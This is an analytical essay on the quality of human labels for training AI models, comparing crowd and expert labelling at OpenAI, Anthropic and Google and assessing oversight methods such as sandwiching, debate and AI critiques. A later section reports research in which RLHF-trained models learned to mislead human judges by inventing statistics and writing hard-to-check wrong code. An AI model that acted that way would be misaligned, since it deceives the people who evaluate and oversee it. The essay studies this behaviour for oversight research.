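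The company recruited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, after informal checks suggested that data from the site's general and international workers was considerably worse. It banned a few people whose work was very poor. The researchers also looked at how sophisticated and varied the most active workers' conversations were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter anyone by how often their choices matched the researchers' own.

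Most of Anthropic's labels also came from fewer people than OpenAI's team of 40. When the researchers made this selection, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. If the same share held for the final total of about 162,000 comparisons, each of the 20 would have made some 6,500 on average. A dataset like this may cover many topics and still reflect the tastes of very few people.

Bai and colleagues later labelled about 320 of the same comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time (kappa 0.26), which they called poor. The low agreement is particularly striking because the dataset excluded every comparison in which the worker had chosen the weakest available degree of preference. However, they suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model also did several percentage points worse on it than on the full dataset.

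The reward model performed much better than that figure suggests. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from the crowdworkers' labels. One likely reason is that the quirks of individual labels partly cancel out when a model learns from many of them. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model was right 86% of the time. Another research team had reported an average human score of 75% on the same test.

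The reward model's worst mistakes all concerned honesty. In one example written by people, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits that it doesn't know, and the other confidently gives an explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model strongly preferred the wrong explanation. Crowdworkers had probably taught it such preferences, since they did little fact-checking and often chose replies with dead web links. Collecting more labels made in the same way would not correct the problem.

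As at OpenAI, each doubling of the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about the same amount. Bai and colleagues also made new labels more useful by retraining their models roughly once a week, for about five weeks, and giving crowdworkers the latest versions to talk to. The 22,000 comparisons collected this way covered better replies than the earlier data, and workers preferred the models trained with them. The weekly schedule kept the main advantage of OpenAI's 2019 system, fresh examples from a changing model, without requiring constant labeling during training.

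### Comparing the two approaches

| Study and labellers | Question | Researchers with each other | Labellers with researchers | Labellers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, freelancers | Best of four Reddit summaries | 61% (0.48) | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, trained labellers, subset | Better of two summaries | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) | – |
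| The same, whole training set | Better of two summaries | – | 73% (0.46) | 72% (0.44) |
| Ouyang and colleagues, screened contractors | Ranking of four to nine answers | – | – | 72.6% (0.45) |
| The same, unscreened contractors | Ranking of answers | – | – | 77.3% (0.55) |
| Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers | Better of two chat replies | – | 63% (0.26) | – |

The numbers in brackets are kappas, calculated from the agreement rates assuming that chance agreement is 25% for choosing the best of four and 50% otherwise.

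Agreement depends heavily on which pairs people see, so the second-to-last column does not reliably rank labelling methods, even though it shows much higher agreement for OpenAI's trained labellers than for Anthropic's crowdworkers. In the summary project alone, agreement ranged from about 65% for the hardest pairs and weakest labellers to about 85% for the easiest pairs and best labellers. Two replies from the same chatbot may be very similar, and people have more to disagree about in an open conversation than in a summary of fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

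The work behind each label also differed. Anthropic's crowdworkers spent part of their time writing new prompts as well as judging the replies, whereas about 80% of the prompts used for ranking in InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers. The finished models are hard to compare too, because they differed in size and purpose and the companies tested them on different people.

If the researchers' judgement is treated as correct, and both groups are assumed to have judged equally difficult pairs, a label that matches that judgement 73% of the time carries about 0.16 bits of information about it. A lightly checked label, which matches it 63% of the time, carries about 0.05 bits, so it is worth collecting only if it takes less than about a third as much human time, including its share of training and checking. Anthropic collected two and a half times as many comparisons as OpenAI had for its summaries,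 which makes light checking look reasonable but doesn't show that it produced a better model. A proper test would give both kinds of labeller the same prompts and the same number of paid hours, then compare the resulting models.

### Whose judgement counts as correct

The calculation above treats every disagreement with a researcher as a mistake. That suits the summary project, where Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments" and hired labellers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. It suits a general chatbot less well. The same researchers wrote that their own labels would probably be the wrong standard for more complex goals, where people may disagree about what the model should do. They also wrote that labellers should include people from the groups the model affects.

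According to an argument from 2026, annotators may extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or hold authority of their own. The summary labellers extended the designers' judgement, so training them to agree with the researchers made sense. Labellers who report whether a paragraph is confusing supply evidence about how readers will react. For that work a developer wants varied and independent labellers, because coaching them towards one answer could destroy the information they were hired to provide. If labellers have authority because they belong to the public that must live with the system, an unusual answer is closer to a minority vote than to an error, and the developer needs a fair way of choosing who takes part.

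Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the preferences of its labellers, of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and of the customers who supplied the prompts. The researchers told labellers to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. Some answers that were right under the first instructions would therefore have been wrong under the second.

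Labellers can also disagree for several reasons at once. Ziegler and colleagues noted that labellers often had to choose between summaries with different faults, with no rule for deciding which fault was worse. In one example from the 2020 project, a woman who grew up without her mother writes about her fear of shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covers most of her worries but overstates one of them, while the other is accurate but leaves most of them out. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. When researchers discussed pairs with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, so people can resolve many such cases by talking, although some may just give way to a colleague. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe a summary's problems instead. Two labellers who disagree about which fault matters most may still agree that both faults are real.

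In a 2026 analysis, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts. If those annotators were careless, the new classifications are probably better. But people can also be inconsistent because they find a case borderline, and removing them then makes the remaining group look more certain than the public is. The percentage doesn't show which explanation is right. A developer could learn more by asking the removed annotators to explain a sample of their answers, though this would take time.

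Commercial practice has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach than to Anthropic's early one. The vendor contracts that Lambert describes involve long instructions and weeks of calibration, so the buyer largely decides what counts as a good answer. Labellers therefore mostly apply the designers' judgement, whether or not anyone has considered the alternatives.

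## A few hundred expert labels against 100,000 crowd labels at Google

OpenAI spent heavily on checking its labellers and Anthropic collected more labels instead, but neither company tested both approaches on the same task. Krause and Chang (2025) came closer to doing so at Google Ads. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, they compared language models trained on about 100,000 crowd labels with the same models trained on 250 to 450 ads labelled by experts. The larger of the two models agreed with experts much more closely after training on the expert labels, while the smaller one did about equally well either way.

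The models had to decide whether an ad breaks a rule, such as a ban on clickbait, so each label is a category rather than a choice between two answers. Old labels go out of date as Google changes its rules and advertisers come up with new kinds of unsafe ads. In the worst case, Google has to retrain its model on entirely new data. Another Google Ads team had already reported in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024) that human labels were expensive because reviewers had so little time.

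The crowdworkers presumably lacked a detailed knowledge of Google's advertising policies. Krause and Chang don't describe the training, pay or instructions of either group.

### Finding the ads that experts should see

Showing experts a random sample of ads would waste most of their time, since fewer than 1% of the ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait. The team used a language model to find more useful ones:

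1. The model receives a written description of the forbidden content, with few or no examples, and labels a large number of ads as clickbait or benign. At this stage it misses much of the clickbait.
2. Software groups similar ads into clusters, separately for the two labels. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps with a benign one, the model has given different labels to similar ads and is probably confused.
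3. From the overlapping clusters, the software picks pairs of ads that lie closest together but have opposite labels. If there are too many pairs for the experts to review, it favours those that cover more of the variety among the ads.
4. Experts label the chosen ads, and the software splits these at random into a training set and a test set.
5. The team trains the model on the first set and measures its agreement with the experts on the second. The retrained model then labels ads again, and the loop repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

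This is a form of active query selection. Even policy experts disagree about some ads, so the team had no set of correct labels to compare against. It therefore measured everything in Cohen's kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance.

### What the models learned

The two models were versions of Google's Gemini Nano, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. The team trained both on two tasks and called one harder because experts agreed less on it.

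| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| Expert-labelled training ads | 400 to 450 | About 250 |
| Expert-labelled test ads | About 250 | About 150 |
| Rounds of selection and training | 6 | 5 |
| Kappa, experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Kappa, crowd with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Kappa, larger model with experts: crowd labels, then expert labels | 0.36, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.38 |
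| Kappa, smaller model with experts: crowd labels, then expert labels | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.13, 0.13 |

Krause and Chang report that the larger model improved by 55 to 65%, which is the relative rise in kappa. Plain agreement rose less. About 40% of the expert-labelled ads broke the rule. If the model flagged the same share, its agreement with the experts rose from about 69% to 79% of ads on the easier task and from 63% to 70% on the harder one. The experts agreed with each other on roughly 90% of ads, and all four models stopped improving well below that level.

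The test sets were also small. With 250 test ads, a kappa of 0.56 has a margin of error of about ±0.1, and with 150 ads, a kappa of 0.38 has a margin of about ±0.15. The gain on the easier task is therefore fairly reliable, but the gain on the harder one could be partly due to chance. Krause and Chang report one number for each condition and no repeated runs.

The crowdworkers agreed with the experts slightly more than the best models did (0.59 against 0.56, and 0.41 against 0.38). The larger model trained on the crowdworkers' labels agreed with the experts far less, although it would have matched the crowdworkers if it had learned to answer as they did. At Anthropic, a reward model trained on crowd labels agreed with researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Wrong labels alone therefore probably don't explain the poor results of the crowd-trained models at Google.

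### Expertise, selection and balance changed together

The two training sets differed both in who labelled the ads and in which ads they contained. The experts labelled borderline ads that the model had trouble classifying, and later rounds focused on those it still had trouble with. The ads in the crowd set were not selected this way.

The share of violations also differed, at about 5% in the crowd sets and 40% in the expert sets. This was largely because of how the ads were selected. Every pair sent to the experts contained one ad that the model had classified as a violation.

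The crowd sets contained more violations than the expert sets, about 5,000 (5% of 100,000) against about 180 in a set of 450. But when violations are rare, even a low error rate means that many of the flagged ads don't break the rule. Suppose labellers are right about 95% of ads, whether or not the ad breaks the rule. If 5 ads in 100 break it, the labellers will on average correctly flag 4.75 and wrongly flag 4.75, so half of the flagged ads are mistakes. If 40 in 100 break it, the same labellers will correctly flag 38 and wrongly flag 3, so only 7% are mistakes.

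Their kappa would also rise from 0.63 to 0.90 with no change in their skill. Google measured its kappas on ads of which 40% were violations, so those kappas don't apply to ordinary traffic.

To find out how much expertise contributed, Google would have needed some further conditions.

| Labellers | Ads | Did Google report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 100,000, about 5% violations | Yes |
| Experts | 250 to 450 chosen by the loop, about 40% violations | Yes |
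| Crowd | The same chosen ads | No |
| Experts | 250 to 450 random ads | No |
| Crowd | The 100,000 with most benign ads removed, to reach 40% violations | No |

Training on crowd labels for the chosen ads would isolate the effect of expertise most directly. It should also have taken little extra work, because the team measured the crowd's agreement with the experts on those ads and so must already have had the labels. Removing benign ads from the crowd set would have taken no human time and left about 12,500 ads.

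A model trained on expert labels of random ads would probably have been poor. At a violation rate of 5%, a random sample of 450 ads would contain only 22 or 23 violations, and experts would have to read about 3,600 ads to find 180. The selection therefore made each ad the experts labelled about eight times as likely to be a violation.

Even with all five results, the effects might not add up. Expertise may matter a great deal for a borderline ad but hardly at all for an obviously harmless one. In that case, experts would be worth hiring because of the gain from selecting which ads they label.

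### Comparisons that hold more constant

In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers, students and an expert label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The expert was a doctoral student who had done this kind of labelling before. In the crowdworker and student groups, three people labelled each sentence and the majority decided. In the simpler task, labellers recorded which aspects of the restaurant the reviewer judged, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was favourable. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the aspect.

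On the simpler task, training on the expert's labels instead of the crowd's made almost no difference. A Llama model trained on the crowd's labels scored 85.6 out of 100 on a separate set of expert-labelled sentences, and one trained on the expert's labels scored 86.4. On the harder task, the scores were 65.5 and 71.5, and the expert's advantage ranged from 5 to 13 points for the other three models.

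Students' labels brought the Llama model to 69.3 on the harder task, closing nearly two thirds of the gap, although most of the students had little or no labelling experience. Crowdworkers often marked phrases that were too long or split one phrase into several. Much of the expert's advantage therefore seems to have come from applying the labelling rules correctly, which non-experts can also learn to do.

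The comparison favours the expert, however, because the expert corrected labels from an earlier project, accepting 1,333, changing 92 and removing 10. The expert labels therefore included the work of several people.

Google's study had no condition in which a crowd labelled chosen items, but a study of content moderation had a similar one. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained four models to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, and compared crowd labels with labels from language models. With crowd labels on 530 comments chosen for the model's uncertainty, the four models scored 0.703 to 0.714 on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 0.677 to 0.702 with crowd labels on 530 random comments, and 0.725 to 0.740 with crowd labels on all 3,800. None of the four selection methods they tried was reliably better than random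 choice.

Selection had less room to help in that study than at Google, because a language model had already removed comments that weren't about immigration and the researchers had enriched the sample with likely cases of hostility. Hakimi and colleagues warn that selection might help more in an unfiltered pool. Ordinary ad traffic is unfiltered, so their result doesn't count strongly against Google's method. It does suggest that a few hundred crowd labels can achieve much of what several thousand do.

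The crowd's labels were also close to an expert's. When a specialist labelled 120 of the TikTok comments without seeing the crowd's answers, the kappa was 0.73 with the crowd's majority and averaged 0.65 with individual crowdworkers. Google's crowd did worse, at 0.59 and 0.41, but it was labelling ads selected for being confusing.

A fair test of crowdworkers would also use their labels well. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) reports that methods for choosing which items to label generally work better when they are designed for fallible labellers than when they only look for informative items. Labellers make the most mistakes on borderline items, so a method that trusts every answer may be most affected by errors on the items it chooses.

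*REALM* (2026) trained a model to estimate each crowdworker's reliability while it learned the task. On a dataset of attacks in Wikipedia discussions, half the workers agreed with the correct labels barely more often than chance, but the model still reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for a model trained on correct labels. Krause and Chang don't mention correcting for worker reliability, so their crowd baseline may understate how well a model can learn from 100,000 crowd labels.

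### The break-even price of an expert label

Practitioners who regard experts as the gold standard often can't use them regularly. In interviews for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), seven said that limits such as cost and time prevented it. Google's results suggest that a small number of expert labels may be affordable even if each one is expensive.

Krause and Chang published no prices, but their label counts give a break-even. If two training sets produce equally good models, expert labels are cheaper as long as

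price of an expert label / price of a crowd label < number of crowd labels / number of expert labels.

If each ad needed only one expert label, labelling 450 ads would cost no more than 100,000 crowd labels as long as an expert label cost at most 222 times as much as a crowd label. For 250 ads, the limit would be 400 times. The actual limits are lower because two experts rated each ad and the loop also needed test ads to decide when to stop.

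| What the count includes | Easier task (450 training ads) | Harder task (250 training ads) |
|---|---|---|
| One expert label per training ad | 222 | 400 |
| Two expert labels per training ad | 111 | 200 |
| Two expert labels per training and test ad | 71 | 125 |

A developer who trains on crowd labels may also need an expert-labelled test set. In that case, both sides of the comparison include the cost of the test set, and the middle row is the better estimate.

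In the main round of the TikTok study, six crowdworkers gave 6,650 answers in 18 paid hours, or about one every ten seconds. At that speed, 100,000 crowd labels would take about 270 hours. By the strictest count in the table, the experts would use less human time than the crowd if they spent less than about 12 minutes on each ad for the easier task, or 20 minutes for the harder one.

The margin is smaller when measured in money, because experts earn more per hour. Hakimi and colleagues paid 8.3 cents per comment, including fees. At that price, the strictest break-even is about $6 per expert label on the easier task and $10 on the harder one. An expert paid $100 an hour could spend three and a half to six minutes on each ad, which is still plenty of time to read most ads.

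These figures hold only if the crowd-trained models needed all 100,000 labels. Krause and Chang give no learning curve, so nobody outside Google can tell whether 10,000 would have worked as well. If 10,000 had been enough, every ratio in the table would fall by a factor of ten, and the expert paid $100 an hour would have only about 20 to 40 seconds per ad.

Other moderation data give mixed evidence on how much additional labels help. On TikTok comments, seven times as many random crowd labels raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.05. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), a model that labels unsuitable videos was still improving when the researchers had used all their training data. Going from 20% to 100% of that data raised the share of problem videos it found from 55.2% to 63.0%, at a setting where half of the videos it flagged were real problems.

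The break-even calculation fits the smaller Google model best, because its results were nearly the same with either set of labels. The larger model did better with the expert labels, so they could be worth buying even above these prices. But the calculation leaves out the cost of training experts until they agree, running a language model over a huge pool of ads, and keeping experts available for five or six rounds.

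### A test made of the same kind of ads

Google's test sets came from the same selection loop as the expert-labelled training sets. The expert-trained models were therefore trained on borderline ads like those in the test, while the crowd-trained models were trained mostly on ordinary ones. A test on ordinary traffic would have been closer to the models' actual use and might have shown a different gap. Krause and Chang also used the full expert-labelled set to evaluate the crowd condition, so the models may not all have been tested on exactly the same ads.

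*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), which uses a set of photographs of data-centre hardware, controlled for familiarity with the images. The researchers trained a model on images resembling those in the test, once with human labels and once with labels made by another model. Accuracy was 6.2 percentage points higher with the human labels.

A study can hold the number of labels constant in the same way. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), models trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than models trained on equally many labels from a language model. With 7.6 times as many machine labels, the gap shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Both studies compared people with machines, so their results don't show how experts compare with crowds, but Google could have used the same designs.

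### The 10,000-fold claim and the need for agreement

Krause and Chang attribute the factor of 10,000 in the title to larger models in Google's production systems, where they say quality stayed the same or improved. They don't describe the tasks, label counts or tests for those systems. In the published experiment, the reduction was between 222-fold and 400-fold. Their description of this as "three orders of magnitude" is generous, since that would mean a factor of 1,000.

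They also state that expert labels need a kappa above 0.8 to outperform crowd labels reliably. Yet the largest relative gain came on the harder task, where the experts' kappa was only 0.78. On the easier task, the smaller model hardly improved despite a kappa of 0.81. In the four published comparisons, model size predicts success better than agreement between experts does. The threshold may be based on other work at Google, and one success just below it doesn't refute a claim about reliability.

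Krause and Chang promised another post on how to reach such agreement consistently, but it does not seem to have appeared by October 2026. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, from March 2026, addresses the related question of how many people should rate each test item.

Experts agree much less when judging chatbot answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons from a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha did not train models on either group's labels, so the analysis can't show whose labels are more useful. But if Google's method depends on near-unanimous experts, a developer can't assume that a few hundred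 expert comparisons could replace 100,000 crowd comparisons when training a chatbot.

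## When non-experts cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one

Extra labels can't correct a mistake that most labellers share, for example because a wrong answer looks right to anyone who can't check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a language model is rewarded for convincing people who can't check its answers. After the model was trained this way, people accepted far more of its wrong answers, although it had become no better at the tasks. Other researchers later found faults in the training setup, which limit how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF.

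### Three minutes for a passage and ten for a program

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Judges saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The judges could therefore read at most a fifth of a typical passage. Groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers.

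In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Judges had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

The judges had relevant skills or experience, but they did not know the particular passage or program and had too little time to learn it. The 35 readers, hired through Upwork, were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten programmers were students with experience of Python. The researchers had already dropped people who did badly in a trial round, including some who simply agreed with the model. The judges were also well paid. A reader earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $60 and $30 an hour if each took three minutes.

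Having people judge every answer during training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from different models. For programming, a trial had shown that judges typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two judges (0.63).

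| Task and reward | Rise in answers judged correct | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The model's true accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Majority voting would probably have increased the error rate.

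The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, at 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. But a developer paying for those nine minutes would get much less information. If right and wrong programs were equally common and judges were equally likely to misjudge either kind, an error rate of 31.3% would give about 0.10 bits per judgement, and one of 45.7% only about 0.005, or roughly a twentieth as much.

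The judges' comments suggest how the model misled them. Before training, the model might begin an argument for a wrong answer by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics, which a judge cited as the reason for agreeing.

Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while some from the trained model passed all three to five of the judge's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58%. The judge could easily find the error in the untrained model's program because its structure was clear, but could not easily find the error in the trained model's program.

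### Why more labels do not remove the mistake

Suppose labellers in effect give an answer half a point for being right and one point for quoting statistics, real or invented. A wrong answer with invented statistics then scores half a point more than a right answer with no statistics, and under the Bradley-Terry formula labellers prefer the wrong answer 62% of the time. A developer can measure this share to within about ten percentage points with 100 comparisons of such pairs, and to within about one point with 10,000. The extra labels make the estimate more precise, but a reward model trained on them still scores the wrong answer higher.

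If labellers instead made random mistakes because they were distracted, and picked the right answer only 62% of the time, the reward model would still learn to give that answer the higher score, and extra labels would make the score more reliable.

Reinforcement learning amplifies mistakes that non-experts share, such as rewarding an answer for an invented statistic. A language model can invent a statistic for almost any question, but it can answer correctly only if it has the knowledge. Answers that exploit the mistake become more common during training because they are an easier way to earn a reward. An error rate that a developer measured before training will therefore be too low for the trained model.

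As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it did with the imperfect rewards.

### Faults in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for these experiments and reran part of the reading task. They found that the software had cut each passage to about a tenth of its average length before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's assessment, the remaining text was too short to settle the question in 86 to 88% of cases. During training, therefore, the model usually had too little text to work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise it because they never received the passage. In the rerun, the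 trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could fit them, and made some smaller changes. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so something besides the missing text probably contributed to the original result. They did not test whether this was the older model or one of the smaller differences.

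They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human judgements, so nobody knows whether people would have accepted fewer wrong answers from the corrected model. They agree that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but think the faults greatly inflated the effect.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They say that cutting texts is common where computing power is limited, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

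That second defence is reasonable for a study of labellers who can't check answers, but it doesn't support the claim that standard RLHF produces this behaviour, because a developer would normally give both the model and the reward model the text. Even so, the judges were misled despite having the passage. The rerun also fits the proposed mechanism, since accuracy improved greatly once the training included the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

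The programming result is more secure, although the software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

### Non-experts who question a model

If non-experts can't check an answer alone, a developer can give them a model as an assistant. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test this help, which became known as sandwiching. Non-experts work with a model that knows more about a subject than they do, and experts who know more than the model check the result only at the end. The help works if the non-experts' answers come close to the experts' answers. The experiment needs experts, but the aim is to find methods that would also work when no expert is available.

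Bowman and colleagues ran such a test in 2022, and people who talked to a language model gave better answers than either the people or the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the original improvement could have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. With this strategy, a person and a model together can do better than either alone, even if the person never learns to spot the model's errors. The advantage shrinks as models become able to answer every question that people can.

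Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which most people would have to guess. Their 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model for several minutes, but the model had been right on three of the four questions (75%) when asked directly.

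The participants corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, though in 20 of those cases the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. Their overall accuracy implies that they also gave wrong answers to about 100 questions that the model had answered correctly. Labellers who add more mistakes than they remove make the data worse than if they had accepted every answer and contributed nothing to training.

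The second study gave people more time and let them search the web. Each of 106 freelancers received 48 questions with GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of useful things to look up. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

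This took about 1,700 hours of human time, at 20 minutes a question, and cost about $89,000 before bonuses, at $17.50 a question. The result was no more accurate than accepting every answer without reading it. Giving people time is therefore not enough when they search for evidence that an answer is right and lack the knowledge to interpret what they find.

### Debate between two models

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Debate is meant to make false claims harder to defend, because an equally capable opponent can attack them. The usual baseline is a single adviser, which argues for the wrong answer half the time.

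In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested debate over texts that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But when a single model advised the judges, stronger models made them less accurate, because judges agreed with the adviser more often whether it was right or wrong. The models tested are now several generations old. The results also depend on the hidden text, because a debater can quote it to settle a dispute. Kenton and colleagues found, also in 2024, that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge.

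In an experiment from October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, debate without a hidden text, on little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). The judges were people with no expertise in these subjects, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge read one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

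Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had 507 participants but, judging by the percentages, only about 92 were in the main debate group. Their final accuracy therefore has a margin of error of about ten percentage points and could be no better than a coin toss. Debate corrected false beliefs, but the resulting labels were still poor.

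Combining judges helped somewhat more. Small groups that voted after the debate, with votes weighted by confidence, were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement. Keeping only the most confident judgements raised accuracy from 61% to 75% but discarded 72% of the judgements, so a developer would have to pay for three to four judgements for each one kept.

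Debate also gave mixed results when weaker language models were the judges. It raised one model's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but another's fell from 85% to 79%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of methods across four games, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability. But with every method, the weaker side caught the stronger one less often as the gap widened.

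### Critiques and evidence

An assistant can also point out faults without arguing for an answer. OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT, and used it to help the people who review that code. In one example, a program checked whether a file was in a permitted folder by comparing the start of the file's path with the folder's name. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around this check by creating another folder with a similar name. A reviewer reading quickly might miss this flaw, but can understand it once someone explains it.

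McAleese and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Reviewers who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a second reviewer preferred critiques written with the model's help to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

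These results also come from an old model. The main measure is which critiques reviewers preferred, but reviewers could prefer a critique that is convincing and wrong. The people helped mainly by filtering out false alarms, since they reported few bugs that the model had missed.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) took the idea further by having people judge critiques, and then critiques of those critiques. On one set of mathematics questions, a model was right 46% of the time, people who critiqued its answers were right 53% of the time, and people who critiqued those critiques were right 56% of the time. On an English test with a larger model, the average time fell from 22 minutes for answering a question to 15 minutes for critiquing a critique. If this holds more widely, critiques could save human time as well as raise accuracy.

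It is less obvious how much of its own opinion an assistant should give. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. A fact-checking model searched the web, chose quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output. They looked most closely at 280 sentences on which the model was least certain, and its verdict was right for only 60.5% of these.

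Unaided raters judged about 69% of these sentences correctly. Search results and quotations raised this to 73%, the only clear improvement among the nine kinds of help. People who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did well when the verdict was right but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, because the verdict encouraged them to defer to the model instead of judging the quotations themselves. Showing raters two opposing cases, much like a one-turn debate, neither helped nor harmed their accuracy.

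With practice, the same pool of raters had improved by a later round from 75% to 83% accuracy on the full set of sentences without help. The quotations no longer made a clear difference, and adding the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A developer who measures an assistant's value in the first week may therefore overestimate its value for the rest of the project.

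### Which parts of a job need an expert

Whether non-experts can judge an answer also depends on the task. In a 2023 study of skin images, three laypeople did about as well as dermatologists at spotting irrelevant or duplicate images on most of the datasets tested. Noticing that two photographs show the same patch of skin takes no medical training, unlike deciding whether a mole is cancerous. A developer who needs a clean set of medical images could therefore have laypeople filter out the irrelevant and duplicate ones, and use doctors only for diagnosis.

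Replacing experts with non-experts does not necessarily save time. In a 2023 study of extracting information from medical texts, non-experts took about as long as experts, and help from a model benefited the non-experts more. Any saving on such work therefore has to come from lower pay.

### Testing whether mistakes are random or shared

Before buying many labels, a developer can check whether non-experts make random mistakes or the same ones. Several non-experts judge the same sample of items, and experts, or careful people with no time limit, establish the right answers. A majority vote will be right much more often than a single non-expert if the mistakes are random, but hardly more often if most people make the same mistakes.

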